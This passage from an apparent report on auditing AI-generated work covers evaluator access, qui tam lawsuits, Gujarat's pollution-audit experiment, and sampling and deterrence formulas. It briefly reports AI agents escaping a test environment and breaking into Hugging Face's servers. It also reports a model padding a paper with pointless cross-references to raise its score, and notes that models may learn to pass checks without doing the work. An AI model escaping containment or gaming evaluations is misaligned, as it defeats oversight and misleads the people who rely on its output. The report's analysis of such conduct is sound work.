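- the prompts, source files, code and logs for each output;
- the right to choose which outputs to check, so that the producer can't offer only its best work;
- specialists in the subject, such as medicine or tax law;
- a way to warn everyone who relies on an output that turns out to be wrong.

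They would also need many more people. If six evaluators each checked one report per working day, they would get through about 1,400 a year. That could be enough for a random sample, but not to check everything a large firm produces with AI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors with access to documents still depend on employees to tell them which ones matter. A dispute at OpenAI has made it harder to assume that employees will do so. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August.

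OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

The researchers dispute this. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter states that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

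The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish an inconvenient disclosure. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees can't tell exactly what the three did wrong.

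The same problem would arise in audits of AI outputs. An analyst who knows that a colleague deleted a failed run from the log can save an auditor weeks of searching, but will probably keep quiet if the rules on talking to auditors are vague. Written rules should state what employees may share with an auditor, and employees should have somewhere to report a concern if their manager objects.

### When the evidence is private

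A common explanation for the outsiders' success in science is that the evidence was public. The record supports this for images and references, which anyone can check in the published paper. It also fits Data Colada's work on the insurance data, since the spreadsheet was public.

Insiders sometimes did better than outsiders because they could see more of the evidence. Hindawi's staff had the reviews, and Stapel's colleagues worked in his department. Carlisle found far more false data once he usually had patients' spreadsheets, which he could ask for because he was an editor of the journal. Public successes are also easier to count than private ones, since a university that quietly deals with a case may leave no trace of it. A better explanation than outsider status is that checking works when someone willing to report a problem can also see the evidence, and publication is an easy way to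 arrange that.

Much AI output is never published, and its logs rarely are. An independent outsider cannot check a private report, and even a published one may not show where its numbers came from. For work that supports a public decision, such as a review of welfare penalties, the simplest solution is to publish the report with its sources, code and data, after removing personal information.

Confidential work needs a substitute for publication. The producer could deposit its logs, or at least their hashes, with an outside body when the work is finished. An auditor could later choose outputs at random and inspect the matching files on site. The contract should guarantee the auditor's right to publish the result and disclose what the producer withheld. Auditors should have legal protection if they follow agreed rules, including giving the producer a chance to respond. Otherwise, the producer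 could use a confidentiality clause to silence them.

Giving auditors access also creates risks for the producer. Files may contain trade secrets or patients' records, and an auditor can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A producer can reasonably limit auditors to what they need to check a claim and require them to view it on the producer's own machines, but it should not choose which claims they check.

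## Who pays for checking, and how much to buy

An auditor with access to all the files still needs time to read them, and somebody has to pay for that time. Who pays affects how much auditors can do and how willing they are to report bad news.

### Volunteers, donors and grants

Most sleuths are unpaid, and the organisations that support them depend largely on gifts. The Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit behind Retraction Watch, relies on grants and donations, which also support a database of retractions, a residency programme for sleuths and a fund named after Elisabeth Bik, according to its *Support our work*. Volunteers' work has led to many retractions, but nobody can tell them which papers to check, and they can stop at any time.

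Funders can direct the work through grants. In June 2025, the same nonprofit launched the Medical Evidence Project with $900,000 from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Retraction Watch, 2025). James Heathers, who co-invented the GRIM test, wrote on his blog jamesclaims that it was one of the first formally funded projects of its kind. Gizmodo's *Million-Dollar Project Aims to Expose Bad Medical Research* describes a two-year effort with up to five investigators and a tip line. If all five worked full time, the grant would provide $90,000 per person per year, which would also have to cover software and overheads.

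Five people can't check the whole medical literature, so the project looks for flawed papers that affect health guidelines. Dreger explains in *How to spot errors in medical research publications* that the project's analysts mainly use statistical tests for inconsistent numbers, including a new tool called GRIM-U. Starting with influential papers is a sensible use of a small budget, because one bad trial behind a guideline can harm more patients than hundreds of flawed papers that nobody reads. But grant funding is temporary, and this grant ends around the middle of 2027.

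### Publishers' screening and bounties for errors

Publishers pay for screening software out of their regular income, which is steadier funding than a grant. Screening also catches problems before publication, as it did in the American Society for Microbiology's trial of Imagetwin. There seem to be no public figures on what publishers spend on screening, which makes it hard to compare screening with other methods. Publishers that charge authors also have a reason not to check too closely, as Hindawi's losses showed.

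A bounty pays people for the errors they find. Malte Elson of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan of the University of Leipzig started a programme called ERROR in February 2024, with a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs, according to Horizons (2024). Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* quotes Elson on the rates. Reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a highly cited paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, up to 2,500 francs. The paper's authors get 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

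At the full rate, checking a sound paper therefore costs 1,500 francs, and the starting budget would cover about 166 such papers, or fewer if reviewers found serious errors. The programme began slowly. It had sent almost 60 invitations by May 2024, and The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported soon afterwards that one review was complete and 12 were under way.

Authors have to agree before ERROR checks their paper. This gives reviewers access to data and code, but anyone who has knowingly fabricated results can refuse. The programme is therefore better at finding honest mistakes than fraud, and its error rates may not apply to papers whose authors refused.

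One of ERROR's goals is to work out whether error detection is worth paying for. In *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Elson, Hussey and colleagues plan to count the running costs and the cost of leaving papers unchecked. They also want to include later grants for research that builds on a flawed paper, and the loss of better ideas that scientists might have pursued instead. These last two could be much larger than the reviewers' fees, but they are much harder to measure.

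### The Dana-Farber settlement

Sholto David earned far more from one case than any of these programmes pays. He had already published his findings about duplicated images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute when Eugenie Reich, a Boston lawyer and former science journalist, told him he could sue. Grove (2026) interviewed her about the case in *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud*.

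The lawsuit relied on the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the federal government. Its qui tam provisions let a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. A case goes like this:

1. The whistleblower files a complaint, which stays secret for at least 60 days.
2. The government investigates and decides whether to take over the case or leave it to the whistleblower.
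3. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each violation. Many defendants settle first.
4. The whistleblower receives up to 30% of the proceeds. The share depends on whether the government took over and on how much the whistleblower contributed.

David filed his complaint in April 2024, three months after his blog post. In December 2025, Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million. The US Department of Justice put David's share at $2,625,000, or 17.5%, which Grove reports he will divide with his lawyers. The full share is nearly three times the grant for the Medical Evidence Project. If David had only been a witness in a case the government brought itself, he would have received nothing.

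In the settlement, Dana-Farber admitted that six National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants had funded the work behind the 14 publications with faulty images, and that it had spent grant money in ways the rules did not allow. It also admitted that a supervising researcher had not overseen the work properly. Another researcher had won four NIH grants with applications that discussed one of their papers without disclosing that it contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data.

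The government also contended that Dana-Farber had falsely certified that it was complying with its grant terms. No court ruled on this, and the settlement involved no finding of liability. Dana-Farber received credit for cooperating, including by handing over documents without a subpoena and disclosing further allegations that the government could use.

Reich told Grove that she now gets more inquiries than she can handle. She estimated that six to twelve other lawyers are interested in such cases, up from perhaps one in 2023. David may be the first outsider to receive such a large award for work based on public documents. His one payout seems to have attracted more professional help to fraud detection than years of unpaid work did, although this is Reich's impression and she benefits from the demand.

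### What qui tam cannot reach

The False Claims Act covers only money from the US federal government. David could use it because NIH had paid for the research. It would not have helped Christopher Rudge with Deloitte's report for the Australian government, and it doesn't cover privately funded papers or a company's internal reports. Reich said British whistleblowers have few options beyond telling the funder or the media, since the UK Research Integrity Office has no legal power to intervene in a university's investigation.

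The Act also punishes only people who act "knowingly", which includes deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it, but not making an honest mistake. Suppose a contractor bills a US agency for an AI-written report with invented sources. If the contractor's staff knew that the model often invented sources and never checked any, a whistleblower could argue that they were reckless. If they checked carefully and missed one, the Act would not apply. The Act probably doesn't cover most invented references in scientific papers either, because an author who carelessly includes one has rarely made a false claim for federal money.

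Sleuths face another obstacle because they usually publish what they find. Courts must dismiss a qui tam suit based on allegations that are already public through certain channels, unless the government objects or the whistleblower is an "original source" of the information. David's success came through a settlement, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat another sleuth who blogs about their findings before suing.

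The government can also end a case against the whistleblower's wishes. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, and lost her job on the day she reported her concerns to the US Food and Drug Administration. She sued in January 2021 over the integrity of the trial. The government first declined to take part, then stepped in to have the case dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would create a heavy litigation burden. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026 (*United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). Whatever the merits of her claims, the decision shows that a whistleblower can spend years on a case and receive nothing because the government doesn't want it to continue.

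In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled in a Medicare billing case that qui tam violated the US Constitution. The judge reasoned that private whistleblowers who enforce federal law are "officers of the United States", whom the president or another authorised official must appoint. On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in *United States of America v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). It held that whistleblowers are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position. Their role is personal and ends with the case, and they get a share of the proceeds instead of a salary.

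The Eleventh Circuit settled only the Appointments Clause question and sent two other arguments back to the lower court. Both concern whether a private person may use the government's power to enforce the law without enough control by the president. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the issue. Related challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

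Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the 2025 fiscal year, and such cases brought in about $5.3 billion, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The Dana-Farber settlement was about 0.3% of that. Qui tam law works well for a few large cases with strong evidence, but it can't pay for routine checking.

### When the audited party picks the auditor

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees, or about $200–300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees. Taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study,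 cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
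- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per plant and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

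Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the new system.

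The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* translates into a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very high readings. Capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

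Because the researchers made the changes as a package, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, so the pay change probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a plant could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

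Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), it still had not introduced on-site repeat checks four years later, so its version was one the experiment had not tested. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the new system and changed nothing. Cost was probably not the only reason, since Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Other states also had no existing network of auditors and could have faced legal challenges.

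The experiment covered small and medium-sized factories in one state, so its 80% figure won't carry over directly to AI. But the conflict of interest is the same when a consulting firm hires someone to certify its AI-written reports. Repeat checks should also work well where a second checker can get a clear answer, for example by looking up references or re-running code. They'll work less well where two honest experts may disagree, such as on whether a report's advice is sound.

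### Ways to fund audits of AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be about $10–50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies after a set period.

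This closely resembles Gujarat's central pool, but it lacks the surprise repeat checks. Koivula and Tlaie do call for structural safeguards such as the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews the work. The main objection is that the fund would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying after a critical report. A law could make the contribution compulsory. The fund would pay for assessments of AI models, but somebody would still have to pay for checking what customers produce with them.

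A fee on each piece of work is a more natural way to fund output audits, because the budget grows with the amount of work to check. Gujarat's plants now pay a fixed price for each audit, and software assigns the auditor. Suppose a government charged a 1% fee on consulting reports that used AI. The fee on Deloitte's A$440,000 welfare report would have been A$4,400, enough for about 29 hours of checking at A$150 an hour. That is enough time to look up every reference, but perhaps not to re-run the analysis of the computer code. The main objection is that everyone who pays the fee will want it lower, and if it doesn't cover the cost of checking, auditors will produce only paperwork, as they did at Gujarat's old prices.

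Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible audits. Koivula and Tlaie see this as a long-term option that would require clear laws on who is liable. The main objection is that insurers can't easily price harms that are global and affect many customers at once. A faulty consulting report is closer to the professional mistakes that insurers already cover, but if thousands of firms use the same model, one flaw could lead to many claims at once. An insurer saves money when nobody discovers a mistake, so it has more reason to pay for checks before delivery than for checks on work already in use.

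Technology companies already pay bounties for finding security flaws. Google paid $17.1 million in 2025, including $890,000 for vulnerabilities in AI, according to heise online's *Google*. Those bounties were for finding ways to attack a system, not errors in the text it writes, but a company or government could offer similar rewards for finding fabricated results in published AI output.

The main objection to bounties is the cost of sorting the reports. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) covers three months of a programme for its electronic voting system. Swiss Post and its partner rejected 84 of the 103 reports, accepted five and were still reviewing 14. Swiss Post paid €4,500 in rewards. If each rejected report took two hours to assess at €100 an hour, sorting them cost €16,800, nearly four times as much as the rewards. AI has made the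 problem much worse, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, and the software project cURL stopped paying for reports in January 2026. A bounty for errors in AI output would attract many bad reports too, since a language model can produce a plausible list of errors for any document. A refundable deposit for each report would discourage guessing, but it would also put off some honest critics.

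### How many items to check

Nobody can afford a careful human check of everything AI writes, so a buyer has to decide how large a sample to pay for. Suppose a share *b* of all items is bad and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. The chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad item, the auditor has to bring this down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *b*)

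Here ln is the natural logarithm. When few items are bad, the answer is close to 3/*b*.

| Share of items that are bad | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the collection, as long as it is much larger than the sample. To catch a problem that affects 1% of reports, an auditor needs to check about 299 of them, whether the firm produced 20,000 or two million. If each check takes a working day, 299 checks would take one person about 15 months and, at $90,000 a year, cost roughly $115,000.

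The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item. If the check catches only 70% of them, the auditor has to replace *b* with 0.7*b*, and the sample for a 1% problem rises to 427. Even with a perfect check, an auditor who finds no bad items among 299 can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%, and two million reports could still include thousands of bad ones.

Measuring how common a problem is takes a larger sample than finding one example. If about 2% of reports are bad, an auditor needs to check roughly 750 to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. It makes sense to check more of the highest-risk work, such as reports that affect patients or welfare payments. But the auditor should keep part of the sample fully random, because producers will otherwise learn which work nobody checks.

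### When random checks deter

Random checks can also prevent bad work by making people afraid of getting caught. Suppose someone gains *G* by skipping the proper work, faces a check with probability *p* and pays a penalty *F* if the check catches them. Cheating no longer pays when:

*pF* > *G*

If the penalty for cheating is 20 times the gain, checking just over 5% of the work is enough to deter it. If the penalty is only twice the gain, the auditor has to check more than half.

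In practice the checking rate has to be higher, because checks miss things and authorities don't always act. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, checks catch 70% of bad work, and authorities act on a third of the findings, the required rate rises from 5% to about 21%. The one-third figure is realistic, since journals had retracted about a third of the papers that Richardson and colleagues linked by shared images. Making authorities act on every finding would deter as much as tripling the number of checks, and would probably cost less.

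Penalties for careless AI use have often been small. Deloitte repaid 22% of its fee for the Australian welfare report. If checking the report properly would have cost 2% of the fee, the repayment was 11 times the saving, and a firm that cared only about money would check only if it expected at least a 9% chance of getting caught. Bad publicity adds to the penalty, but no government seems to check close to 9% of its consulting reports for fabricated content.

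The formula is a simplification, since people misjudge risks and many would never cheat, but the evidence from Gujarat fits it reasonably well. Plants cut their pollution mainly where accurate reports would have led to severe penalties. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher pay reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

Deterrence can work on the people who submit AI output, because they know about the checks, want to avoid the penalty and can change what they do. A consultant who expects a check can look up the references before delivery, keep the logs or switch to a better tool. The penalty should apply to carelessness as well as fraud, since punishing only those who knew about a fabrication gives submitters a reason not to look for one.

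A fine doesn't work in the same way on a language model, because the model doesn't pay it and a penalty that arrives months after the work normally doesn't change how the model writes the next report. Developers can penalise fabrication during training, but a model may then learn to pass the check instead of doing the work properly. Oh and colleagues saw something similar without any training, when a model in their test added pointless cross-references to improve a paper's score.

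A random check measures how the model behaves. An invented result in one report gives the auditor reason to suspect other reports from the same model and similar instructions, so the auditor should check more of those. The user can then change the instructions or add a step that looks up every source, and the developer can correct the model. Fining the people who submitted the report helps indirectly, by giving them a reason to make those changes or demand them from the developer.
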